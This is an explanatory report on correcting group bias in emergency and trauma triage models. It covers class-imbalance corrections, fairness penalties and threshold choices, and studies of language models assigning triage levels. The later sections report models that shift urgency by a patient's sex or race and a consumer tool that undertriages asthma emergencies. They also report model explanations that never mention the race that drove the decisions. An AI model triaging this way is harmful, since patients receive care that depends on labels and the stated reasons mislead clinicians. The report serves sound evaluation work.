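Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the records. A class weight multiplies the error on each severe case, so with a weight of 10, one severe case has as much influence as ten non-severe cases. Oversampling adds copies of the severe cases, which has nearly the same effect. Undersampling discards non-severe cases at random. SMOTE, another common method, creates artificial severe cases that lie between a real one and one of its closest neighbours in the data. Developers often resample until the two classes are equally large.

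All these methods change the rate of severe injury that the model learns. If a patient's true risk is *p* and severe cases have a weight of *w*, a model that fits the weighted data well will predict a risk of

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

At the English rate of 3.1%, balancing the classes takes a weight of about 31.

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 24% |
| 3.1% | 50% |
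| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 93% |

Balancing raises every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, so the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same. Flagging patients with a predicted risk above 50% after balancing selects the same people as flagging those above 3.1% before it.

The inflated risk estimates do harm when a hospital treats them as true risks. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false alarms to find one severe case. If the hospital applied that threshold to the balanced model, it would flag patients with a true risk as low as 0.17%. Among patients at that risk, there would be almost 600 false alarms for each severe case.

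In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured how much the corrections inflated the predicted odds in logistic regressions that predicted ovarian cancer from age and two features of the tumour. About 20% of the 3,369 women had cancer. Balancing the training data should in theory make the predicted odds 4.2 times too high, and the measured factors ranged from 3.7 to 4.5. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without a correction.

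With no correction and a threshold of 50%, the basic logistic regression found only 31% of the cancers. Results like this lead developers to rebalance the data, but lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of women with cancer in the training data, worked about as well. Both approaches gave a sensitivity of 69 to 75% and a false positive rate of 22 to 26%. In simulations where only 1% of patients had the outcome, none of the corrections raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it.

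### Flexible models and copied cases

Balancing mostly shifts a logistic regression model's predictions up or down together, so results for logistic regression might not apply to other kinds of model. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, therefore tested several kinds on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. Balancing lowered AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01. It also made predicted risks less accurate, raising the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) by a median of 0.029 to 0.080.

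Their calibration results also show how closely each model follows the formula. The table gives the factor by which predicted odds were too high after balancing, calculated from the published figures. AutoGluon is a program that builds and combines many models automatically.

| Model and outcome | Formula | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease | 8 | 8 | 8 |
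| XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| AutoGluon, undiagnosed diabetes | 24 | 4 | 33 |
| Gradient boosting, death within 48 hours | 21 | 2.5 | 24 |

After undersampling, all four models inflated risk about as much as the formula predicts, or somewhat more. After oversampling, two of the flexible models inflated it far less, probably because a flexible model can fit a separate branch to a copied patient's exact combination of inputs. The copies then mostly affect predictions for the copied patients and barely change those for new patients who resemble them.

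That would be a form of overfitting, and the calibration slopes support this explanation. The slope is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Oversampling reduced it from 0.98 to 0.62 for AutoGluon and from 0.87 to 0.66 for gradient boosting, but only from 1.02 to 0.98 for logistic regression. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar failure in image networks large enough to memorise the examples that had extra weight.

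A developer who has balanced the data can divide the predicted odds by *w* to recover the true risk, but this may not work for flexible models. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations with several machine-learning methods in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the miscalibration.

The study found one clear gain in AUROC. Undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where 1.85% of 3.7 million readings were low. But the forest's calibration slope was 0.11 before any correction, so it was already badly overfitted, and better tuning might have achieved the same gain. The study tested only corrections that fully balanced the classes, and milder ones might do less harm.

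Class corrections can also appear to make a model fairer. In the earlier bell-curve example, a calibrated model with a 7% threshold missed 16% of severe cases in group A and 33% in group B. Lowering the threshold to 3% reduced these rates to 5% and 14%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 9. But false positive rates rose from 34% to 58% in group A and from 17% to 37% in group B. A class weight with a fixed threshold would have the same effect. If a study reported only sensitivity, the weight could appear to have made the model fairer when the gap had narrowed because the model flagged more people.

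### Collecting more data

Collecting more records from a small group can add information that copying or reweighting existing records cannot. The extra records help only if a shortage of data causes the gap between groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for deciding whether to collect more data or change the outcome the model predicts.

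AEquity trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then rebuilds them, on growing samples from each group. It estimates how many records each group needs from how the rebuilding error falls, then repeats this with the groups combined. If combining them makes learning harder, the disadvantaged group is probably more varied, and developers should collect records from that group first. Otherwise, collecting equal numbers from each group should be enough. A large difference between groups with the same label suggests that the label means different things for them.

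The researchers tried AEquity on insurance data in which total cost was a biased measure of need because Black patients had received less care. With 1,024 patients, AEquity showed a difference of 0.47 between Black and White patients rated high-risk by cost. The scale is logarithmic, so one group needed about 39% more records than the other. When the outcome was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was close to zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16).

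AEquity could help with triage labels such as past admissions, but it only measures how similar patients are. Two groups can differ because they have different injuries, and a label can understate need in a way that leaves the groups looking alike, so AEquity can't replace clinical review of a sample of records.

For chest X-rays, choosing data with AEquity narrowed differences in AUROC between groups by 29 to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The method also worked with gradient-boosted trees and with an image network of 86 million parameters, so it isn't limited to models of one level of complexity. But the researchers drew the additional data from records that already existed. A trauma system that sees 155 severe cases from a small group among every 100,000 patients would need another 100,000 patients, or records from elsewhere, to double that number.

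### Group weights and models for one group

A group weight gives every record from a small group more influence, whether or not the patient was severely injured. It can make a shared rule fit that group better and others worse, but it doesn't inflate the group's predicted risk the way a class weight does.

Group weights do the most harm when a model cannot treat the groups differently. In the earlier blood-pressure example, older patients needed a higher cut-off than younger ones. If the model has only one cut-off, giving older patients more weight changes nothing until the weight passes about 34. The best cut-off then jumps to the older patients' level, and many younger patients get a false alarm. A model that can split on age could find the same severe cases without those false alarms.

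Correcting for imbalance may not improve every measure, even in a flexible model. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, trained random forests on 81,563 hospital stays of people with diabetes to predict readmission within 30 days. They weighted racial groups to match a reference population and added markers for missing data. The difference between racial groups in the share flagged as likely readmissions fell from 21 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.648 to 0.640.

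The model became fairer by demographic parity but less fair by equalized odds. Its equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when error rates are equal across groups, fell from 0.44 to 0.29. In a second dataset, of Medicare claims, the difference between groups in the share flagged rose from 69 to 73 percentage points. The researchers changed the weights and the missing-data markers together, so the results don't show which mattered.

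Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, trained a separate model for each small group. Their original neural network identified 61% of all deaths in intensive care but only 50% of deaths among Black patients, who supplied 9.6% of the training records. To train a model for Black patients, they kept everyone's records and added up to 19 copies of the records of each Black patient who had died. They did the same for other racial and age groups, and used each model only for its own group.

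In the four groups compared, sensitivity to deaths in intensive care was 6 to 38% higher than the original model's. Sensitivity to deaths within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis rose from 62% to 78% among Asian patients. Models made for Black and Hispanic patients correctly predicted only 55% and 58% of the Asian patients' deaths. The researchers take this as evidence that groups need specialised models.

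Another explanation is that the method inflates predicted risk for one group. It copies only that group's cases with the rare outcome, so it corrects for class and group imbalance at once. Adding nineteen copies of each case could multiply the group's predicted odds by up to 20 if the model can distinguish its members from other patients. Afrose and colleagues recalibrated each model and chose its threshold using all patients together, which would not remove inflation confined to a small group.

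Two of their results fit this explanation. Race codes ranked higher among the inputs in the breast cancer model made for Asian patients than in the original model. For patients under 30, false positives increased so much that balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell. Comparing AUROCs within each group would show how much of the gain came from ranking patients better and how much from flagging more of them.

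Giving extra weight to Asian patients' deaths raised sensitivity from 62% to 80% without copying any records. An ordinary class weight, applied to all deaths, left predictions for these patients almost unchanged. This is expected if the researchers chose the threshold after weighting, because a new threshold cancels a uniform rise in predicted risk.

### Fairness penalties in training

A developer can also include the gap in the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss *L*, which measures how far predicted risks are from outcomes. A fairness penalty adds a second term, and training then minimises

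average of *L*(*y*, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)) + λ*R*,

where *x* is a patient's inputs, *y* the outcome, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) the predicted risk, *R* a measure of the difference between groups, and λ the importance the developer gives to that difference. To move a model towards equal opportunity, for example, *R* can be

*R* = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*m*<sub>k</sub> − *m*)²,

where *m*<sub>k</sub> is the average predicted risk of severe cases in group *k* and *m* is the average for all severe cases.

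If two groups have the same number of severe cases, with average predicted risks of 40% and 30%, then *m* is 35% and *R* is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. With λ set to 10, the penalty adds 0.05 to the total. Closing the gap lowers the total if it raises the average loss by less than 0.05.

The formula does not specify how to close the gap. Training can raise predictions for severe cases in the worse-off group, lower them in the better-off group, or pull all predictions towards the average. A model that predicted the same risk for every patient would have no penalty but would be useless for triage.

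Pfohl and colleagues tested six penalties on neural networks that predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission. They used three American databases and 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, and increased the penalty weight, λ, in ten steps from 0.001 to 10. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalized odds worsened the AUROC and other performance measures in every group, including those the penalties were meant to help. Calibration generally worsened too. In one experiment, the strongest penalty even increased the violation of equal opportunity between men and women from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

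Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. One raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. It may have reduced overfitting, since the network had more than 500,000 inputs and only 7,813 of the 198,644 patients were Black. But chance could also explain the gain, because the test set contained only a tenth of the patients, which implies about 45 readmissions among Black patients.

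The experiments may overstate how much penalties reduce performance. Pfohl and colleagues kept the network settings that had worked best without a penalty, and they note that setting a limit on the gap might reduce performance less than penalising the gap does. They also tested only neural networks, so the results don't show whether a simpler model would have lost more or less.

### Correcting for intersectional groups

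Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses of accuracy in the largest test on emergency patients, *Intersectional and marginal debiasing in prediction models for emergency admissions*. They predicted whether patients would be admitted, using 160,016 adult visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital there. They compared correcting for race, ethnicity and gender separately with correcting for intersectional groups, such as Black women.

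Multicalibration and FOMO are two methods of correcting for imbalance between groups. Multicalibration adjusts a finished model. It sorts each group's patients into bands of predicted risk and shifts the predictions in any band where their average is too far from the observed admission rate. FOMO retrains the model many times, weighting patients differently each time. It searches for models that combine high balanced accuracy with a low rate of missed admissions in the group where that rate is highest. Making predictions worse for the other groups would improve neither measure.

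| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in calibration error, attributes corrected separately | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Fall in calibration error, intersectional groups corrected | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| Fall in missed-admission rate, intersectional groups corrected | 11% | 6.4% |
| AUROC without correction | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| AUROC after intersectional calibration | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| AUROC after intersectional correction for missed admissions | 0.84 | 0.87 |

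The reductions are relative, so an 11% reduction would lower a missed-admission rate from 14% to about 12.5%. The children's model also lost some positive predictive value after the correction for missed admissions, but mainly at low-sensitivity thresholds, which a triage service would avoid.

Lett and colleagues applied both methods to logistic regression and to random forests, so their study is the most direct evidence here on how model complexity affects a correction. When they corrected for missed admissions, the two kinds of model showed similar trends. The random forests neither lost noticeably more accuracy nor gained noticeably more fairness than logistic regression.

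With very strict multicalibration, the random forests overfitted, and their calibration in intersectional groups worsened on the test patients. Logistic regression had a milder version of the problem, and its improvements in the smallest groups carried over only partly from the training patients. Multicalibration itself makes a model more flexible. With ten groups and ten bands of risk, it can make 100 separate adjustments, some of them based on very few people.

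American Indian and Alaska Native men, the smallest adult group that the study corrected for, had 170 visits. The researchers trained the FOMO models on about a tenth of the adult data, which would include roughly 17 of those visits. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits, but every split drew on the same 170 visits, so the gains for this group remain uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that the label records whether doctors admitted a patient, which may differ from whether the patient needed admission. Doctors admitted 39% of the White adults and 14% of the Black adults in these data. Much of that difference may reflect different illnesses, but the other Boston study described earlier found lower odds of admission for Black patients even after matching. If doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, a correction that calibrates each group to its own admissions will reproduce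 that error more closely. It could also widen the gap between groups in sensitivity to need, which can't be measured from admissions alone.

### Separate thresholds and the use of group membership

A hospital can also keep the model and set a different threshold for each group. In the bell-curve example, thresholds of 9.3% for group A and 4.7% for group B would give both groups an undertriage rate of 23%, and therefore the same sensitivity. But patients with the same predicted risk could then be treated differently depending on their group. A patient in group B with a risk of 5% would get the full trauma team, while a patient in group A with a risk of 8% would not.

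The effect of separate thresholds depends on how the developer chooses them. *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) compared six corrections to a penalised logistic regression, using 191,943 births in Arkansas. The corrections were separate models for each racial group, removing race from the inputs, oversampling to give every group the same number of births, and separate thresholds for three versions of the model. All six raised accuracy for Black patients, and five lowered sensitivity.

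With separate thresholds on the original model, accuracy for Black patients rose from 51% to 74%, while sensitivity fell from 82% to 57%. About 14% of their babies had a low birth weight, so the accuracy formula given earlier implies that the false positive rate fell from about 54% to 24%. Per 1,000 births, the new threshold avoided about 264 false alarms and missed 37 more babies with a low birth weight.

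The researchers chose thresholds that maximise sensitivity plus specificity, weighting a percentage point of each equally. But a missed case could leave a family without preventive care, while a false alarm mainly wastes an outreach visit. Low birth weight was about twice as common among Black babies as among White babies, so the method set a higher threshold for Black patients. In triage, the same method would tend to set a lower threshold for a group in which severe injury is rarer.

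Thresholds chosen on small groups are also unreliable. When Afrose and colleagues gave each group its own threshold, results changed little in the larger groups and worsened in the smaller ones. Some of the smaller groups had only a few hundred patients from which to choose a threshold. The largest improvements they report for their specialised models, such as a 163% rise in sensitivity for Black patients, are relative to this weaker method of using separate thresholds.

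Some corrections, such as group weights, fairness penalties and collecting more data, require knowing a patient's group only during training. Separate models, separate thresholds and multicalibration require it for each new patient. An ambulance crew may not know an unconscious person's race or may guess it wrongly, and patients may refuse to state their group because they fear discrimination.

The law may also restrict such use. *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* notes that in 2022 the US Department of Health and Human Services reinterpreted Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to ban discrimination in the use of clinical algorithms. A hospital could face objections whether it uses separate thresholds or a single one.

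Age is less contentious, and the American field guideline already has a separate blood-pressure cut-off for older people. Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness methods wrongly treat such attributes as interchangeable. They attribute racial differences mainly to structural racism, whereas differences between the sexes may partly reflect physiology. They also warn that using racial categories in a model can reinforce the idea that race is a biological fact.

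### Why some corrections look free and others costly

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Pfohl and colleagues examined the AUROC within each group, while the small losses Lett and colleagues report are for all patients together. If a group supplies 5% of the severe cases and 5% of the others, pairs in which both patients belong to it make up 0.25% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC, so ranking within that group could become much worse without visibly changing the overall AUROC.

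The corrections also had different aims. A model can be well calibrated in every group and still make the best possible predictions, because true risks are calibrated by definition. Giving severe cases the same predicted risks in every group usually reduces accuracy, because groups differ in how common severe injury is and how easy it is to recognise. The penalty study also reported results for penalties (λ) far stronger than a developer would choose, whereas FOMO selects one compromise between accuracy and fairness from each run.

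The drawbacks of a correction also depend on why the model was failing the group. If the model failed to learn a pattern in the group's records, a correction can improve accuracy for the group with little harm to others. If the inputs cannot distinguish the group's severe cases, a correction can only flag more people or make another group worse off. In the birth-weight study, no correction significantly changed the AUROC for any racial group, so the corrections traded false alarms against missed cases without improving the model's ability to tell patients apart.

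A developer can tell whether a correction improved the model or only moved its threshold by setting the same overall false positive rate before and after the correction, then comparing sensitivity and false positives in each group. Doing this for both a logistic regression and boosted trees would show whether flexibility reduces the correction's trade-offs, as the blood-pressure example suggests, or lets the model overfit the few severe cases that have extra weight.

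## Language models used for triage

A hospital can get triage levels from a language model without training one itself. Staff or software send the model a written description of the patient, and it returns a level, often with a reason. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, whereas a logistic regression for triage may have a few dozen.

A model as large as a language model could memorise the few severe cases from a small group if it were fitted to a registry. Most language models don't carry quite the same risk, because they were not trained on the hospital's records. For the same reason, they haven't learned that its doctors admit fewer patients from one group than from another. Their associations between illness, sex and race come from the text their developers used, most of it general and some of it medical. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues,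 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and made the patient Black 97% of the time.

Local bias can return if the hospital trains the model further on its own records or includes past cases in the prompt as examples. Those records and cases contain the triage levels that nurses assigned, including any that were too low.

### The counterfactual test

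Because the bias may come from text that nobody outside the developer can inspect, researchers usually look for it in the model's answers. The counterfactual test has five steps:

1. Turn a patient's record into a short description.
2. Make a copy that differs only in the patient's sex or race, and in the first name if there is one.
3. Ask the model for a triage level for each version separately.
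4. Count the pairs with different levels, and note which version got the more urgent one.
5. Submit some identical descriptions twice, to see how often the answer changes for no reason.

In an invented example, a model gives different triage levels to the male and female versions of 120 patients out of 1,000. It rates the female version less urgent in 80 pairs and the male version less urgent in 40. The flip rate is 12%, but the net shift against women is 4 percentage points (40 patients in 1,000). If the model also gives identical descriptions different levels 8% of the time, much of the flip rate is random. Random changes should favour neither sex, so they largely cancel out in the net shift. Real effects can cancel out too, for example if the model underrates urgency in women with chest pain and overrates it in women with abdominal pain.

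The test measures whether the stated sex or race changes the answer. It doesn't require outcome data, so labels that understate a group's needs can't distort the result. But it can't show which of the two answers was right, so a model that assigned every patient to level III would pass.

It also misses gaps that arise because groups have different injuries. In the earlier example of a model that recognised severe injuries from falls poorly, changing the patient's sex would not change the model's answers, yet the model would still miss severe injuries in more women because more of them had fallen. Finding that gap requires measuring the model's errors against patients' outcomes and comparing the error rates between groups.

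### Changing the patient's sex

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran the test on 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions based on records from a Boston emergency department. Each description gave the patient's age, complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, with an invented first name that matched the patient's sex and race. Five models assigned levels on the Emergency Severity Index. The net shifts below are calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

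| Model | Flip rate | Female version less urgent, per male version less urgent | Net shift against women | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

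The last column covers descriptions without name, age and sex. The two versions of a pair should then be the same text, so any remaining flips are probably random. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, these flips are about as common as in the main test, or more so, which casts doubt on Young and Matthews' conclusion that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation. Removing age may itself make answers less stable, so the column gives only a rough estimate of random variation. Young and Matthews repeated identical descriptions only for Gemini, whose answer changed in 2 of 499 cases.

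The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15 (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44) and fell to 1.00 without the identifying details. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. Gemini showed the same pattern for chest pain, with a ratio of 4.8. Its overall bias against women was concentrated in older patients. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate but a much smaller net shift than DeepSeek, so ranking models by flip rate alone would be misleading.

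DeepSeek failed this check but passed an outcome-based one. At each triage level it assigned, the admission rates for women and men were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. A net shift of about four women in 100 is too small to change those rates much, because most patients at every level are the same people as before.

Changing the instructions had unpredictable effects. Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12 and raised Mistral's flip rate to 34%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with the triage levels nurses assigned. With this instruction, Gemini put 93% of patients on level I, which brought its ratio to 1.00 only because nearly everyone got the same level.

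The models had the opposite fault with the ordinary instructions. Nurses had assigned 16.8% of the sampled patients to level I, but Gemini assigned only 1.6% to that level and rated most of the others level II. This error can affect both versions of a pair, in which case the counterfactual test would not detect it.

### Changing the patient's race

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested for racial bias using 120 emergency cases from the same hospital. They also tested whether a group of models would correct its members' bias, since some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. The table shows the models' answers before any discussion, with 1,440 comparisons per model. Because these comparisons reuse the same 120 cases, they provide less information than 1,440 independent comparisons would.

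| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent | Net shift towards urgent care for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 2.6 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 7.0 points |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 4.8 points |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 6.1 points |

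All five models tended to give the Black version the more urgent level. Sax and colleagues found the opposite in human triage, where Black patients had a higher risk of undertriage, so a language model's bias does not necessarily match the bias in clinical records.

Yet the models were almost equally accurate for both races. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, their answers were off by about 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions.

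The two findings are compatible because most answers did not change, and those that did could move towards or away from the recorded level. Suppose race changes the level for ten patients in 100, and the Black version is one level more urgent every time. If five of those answers move closer to the recorded level and five move further away, the average error is the same for both races. Even if all ten moved closer, the average error would fall by only 0.1 levels, so near-equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal treatment.

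The recorded levels also cannot show whether the shift does harm, because nurses may have underestimated the urgency of some Black patients' conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that the shift is harmful either way, because care then depends on a label and overtriage takes staff from other patients. The shift would also be a poor remedy for undertriage, since nothing suggests that it reaches the patients whom nurses underrated.

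### What happens when models confer

In each group, five copies of one model answered separately, exchanged answers over two rounds, and passed them to a final step that chose the triage level. Wang and colleagues varied which copies could see each other's answers. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the version with a Black patient was still assigned a more urgent level on average. The gap was 0.02 to 0.07 levels, equivalent to moving two to seven patients in 100 by one level. After the discussion, the gap was larger in 12 combinations, smaller in seven and unchanged in one.

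Copies of the same model share its tendencies, so combining their answers can average out random errors but not a common one.

Hiding race from the final step barely changed the gap, because the five answers already reflected race. Warning every copy about bias enlarged the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem, because in a further run with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race.

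Wang and colleagues propose showing each copy of the model a version of the patient's description with a different race, or with none stated. When every copy could see all the others' answers, this reduced the difference between the answers of copies shown the Black and White versions by 67 to 94%. Leaving race out of every description is simpler and worked as well. It necessarily removes the difference, and average error stayed within 0.04 triage levels of the ordinary group's.

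### Indirect clues

Patient descriptions that leave out race can still include details that are more common in one group than in another. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such details, including insurance, housing and how the patient arrived. Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each detail, added these sentences one at a time to 220 patient descriptions, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a triage level.

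For about three-quarters of the details, the two sentences led to significantly different average levels. Chance alone would produce only one or two such differences. Other details moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not, which suggests that the topic affected the model more than the meaning did.

The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and White patients were more likely than Black patients with the same triage level to arrive that way. White patients could therefore get more urgent levels even if the model was not given anyone's race. A test that changes only the stated race would miss this effect, because both versions of the patient arrive in the same way.

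Zhang did not measure the size of the resulting racial gap. Some of the sentences also contain more than the detail they are meant to test. The ambulance sentence mentions a delay in finding transport, and another mentions that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, which a nurse could reasonably take into account. Ambulance arrival is informative about severity, so removing it might reduce accuracy for everyone.

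### Accuracy against locally trained models

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted trees trained on each hospital's own records. One task was to use information available at triage to predict which patients would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.894 for the boosted trees, 0.602 for GPT-4 and 0.517 for GPT-3.5.

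GPT-4 had smaller group gaps than the boosted trees in all 12 comparisons, which covered race, sex and age on two tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that the boosted trees had learned local biases that GPT-4 was not exposed to. GPT-4's poor accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.60, could also explain the result. A model that guesses at random flags the same share of severe and non-severe patients in every group, so its gaps are zero. Adding noise to the boosted trees' predictions until their AUROC fell to 0.60 would show how much of the difference remains at equal accuracy.

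Later comparisons found smaller gaps between language models and conventional models. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks, and only one beat the conventional models, on one measure of one task. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) predicted which emergency patients would return after discharge and need admission. At one hospital, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.723 for boosted trees. At another, GPT-5 mini reached 0.789, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression.

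Gemini also used the clinical notes, while the boosted trees used only structured data, so Gemini's advantage may come from the extra information. However, about 24% of the summaries it wrote contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support.

Language models may be most useful where local data are scarce. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on 580 Korean emergency patients whose triage levels experts had later reviewed. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.60 without examples and 0.67 when the prompt included 40 similar past cases. A logistic regression trained on 689 patients scored 0.37, and XGBoost scored 0.06. XGBoost's score is so close to chance that the researchers may have fitted it badly, which would make the language models look better by comparison.

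### Tests closer to real use

*Trauma triage is challenging* (Goldbaum, 2026), the University at Buffalo's account of its own research, describes the only one of these studies about trauma. The researchers tested a language model on the cases of 133 children for whom a hospital had activated its trauma response. The model read transcripts of calls from ambulance crews, in which more than 98% of the words were non-medical, and recommended a level of response. It was about as accurate as trauma staff. The odds that staff would correct a wrong decision tripled when they saw the model's output.

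That result concerns only decisions that were already wrong. A hospital would also need to know how often staff abandon a correct decision because of the model's output. Goldbaum's account does not include the model version or results by patient group. With only 133 children, group results would be imprecise. If accuracy were about 80% and half the patients were girls, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between girls and boys would extend about 14 percentage points either way.

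Members of the public can also ask a language model whether to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, which ran on GPT-5 mini. They gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying the patient's race, sex and other details. The tool undertriaged 52% of emergencies, a figure that attracted wide attention.

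The 52% undertriage rate comes from 64 answers about only two conditions. The tool advised waiting for a doctor's appointment in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It correctly sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including those answers would lower the rate to 17%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also criticises the test format, which required the tool to choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions.

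Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their test could have missed a large one. In cases that clearly needed prompt care, the tool undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of patients with no stated race. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of undertriage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds for patients with no stated race. The figures for women and men were identical to these.

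### Are larger or newer models less biased?

Model size has no clear relationship with bias in Wang and colleagues' results. The smallest model, Phi-4, had the smallest net shift, but the second smallest, Mistral, had the largest. The models come from different developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. A better test would compare several sizes from one developer. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, had a net shift in the middle, so medical training did not obviously reduce bias.

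The evidence on newer models is mixed. Lee and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, changing the patient's sex and race together. The two newest, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, showed no significant effect of sex or race alone. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, rated women 0.27 levels more urgent than men on average when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, the opposite of DeepSeek-V3.1's bias.

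Gemini-3-Flash, a later model, did rate women as less urgent in Young and Matthews' test, but the net shift was only 1.7 points. Young and Matthews could detect a shift that small with thousands of pairs, while Lee and colleagues could easily have missed it in their much smaller public sample, so the result doesn't mean that Gemini became more biased.

Accuracy has improved more clearly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. But more accurate models are not necessarily less biased. In Young and Matthews' test, the two models that agreed most closely with nurses, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, were also the two with a clear bias against women.

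Most of the models in these bias tests are small or have since been replaced, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. The same fairness instruction reduced Gemini's bias but nearly quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate, so a result for one model and prompt may not hold after a hospital changes either.

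## Choosing a model and checking it in use

A hospital with several candidate models may find that one is the most accurate, another has the narrowest gap between groups, and a third does best for the group with the most missed cases. Developers should agree on how to weigh these results before they see them. Otherwise they can easily choose the measure that favours the model they already prefer.

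### A selection procedure

1. Name the patient groups to compare.
2. Set the highest acceptable overtriage rate and state its formula.
3. Set the lowest acceptable sensitivity for every group.
4. Choose each model's threshold on one set of patients so that all the models have the same overall false positive rate, then test them together on new patients.
5. Discard any model that falls below the minimum sensitivity in any group.
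6. Compare the rest on overall sensitivity, worst-group sensitivity, the gap and ease of use. If the differences lie within the uncertainty, choose the simpler model.

Staff can judge an overtriage limit more easily when it is stated as a workload. In a hospital that sees 10,000 injured patients a year, 500 of them severely injured, a false positive rate of 35% means 3,325 needless alerts a year, or about nine a day.

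The minimum sensitivity is harder to set. The College's target of 5% undertriage would require a sensitivity of 95%, which Bakidou and colleagues' model reached only with a false positive rate of 61%. If no model can meet the minimum, the hospital keeps its current triage, which may miss more patients. A more useful minimum is the sensitivity of current triage in each group, measured at the same false positive rate, plus the improvement needed to justify the change.

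If a small group's result is too uncertain to show whether a model meets the minimum, the hospital can run the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff, until there are enough severe cases to decide.

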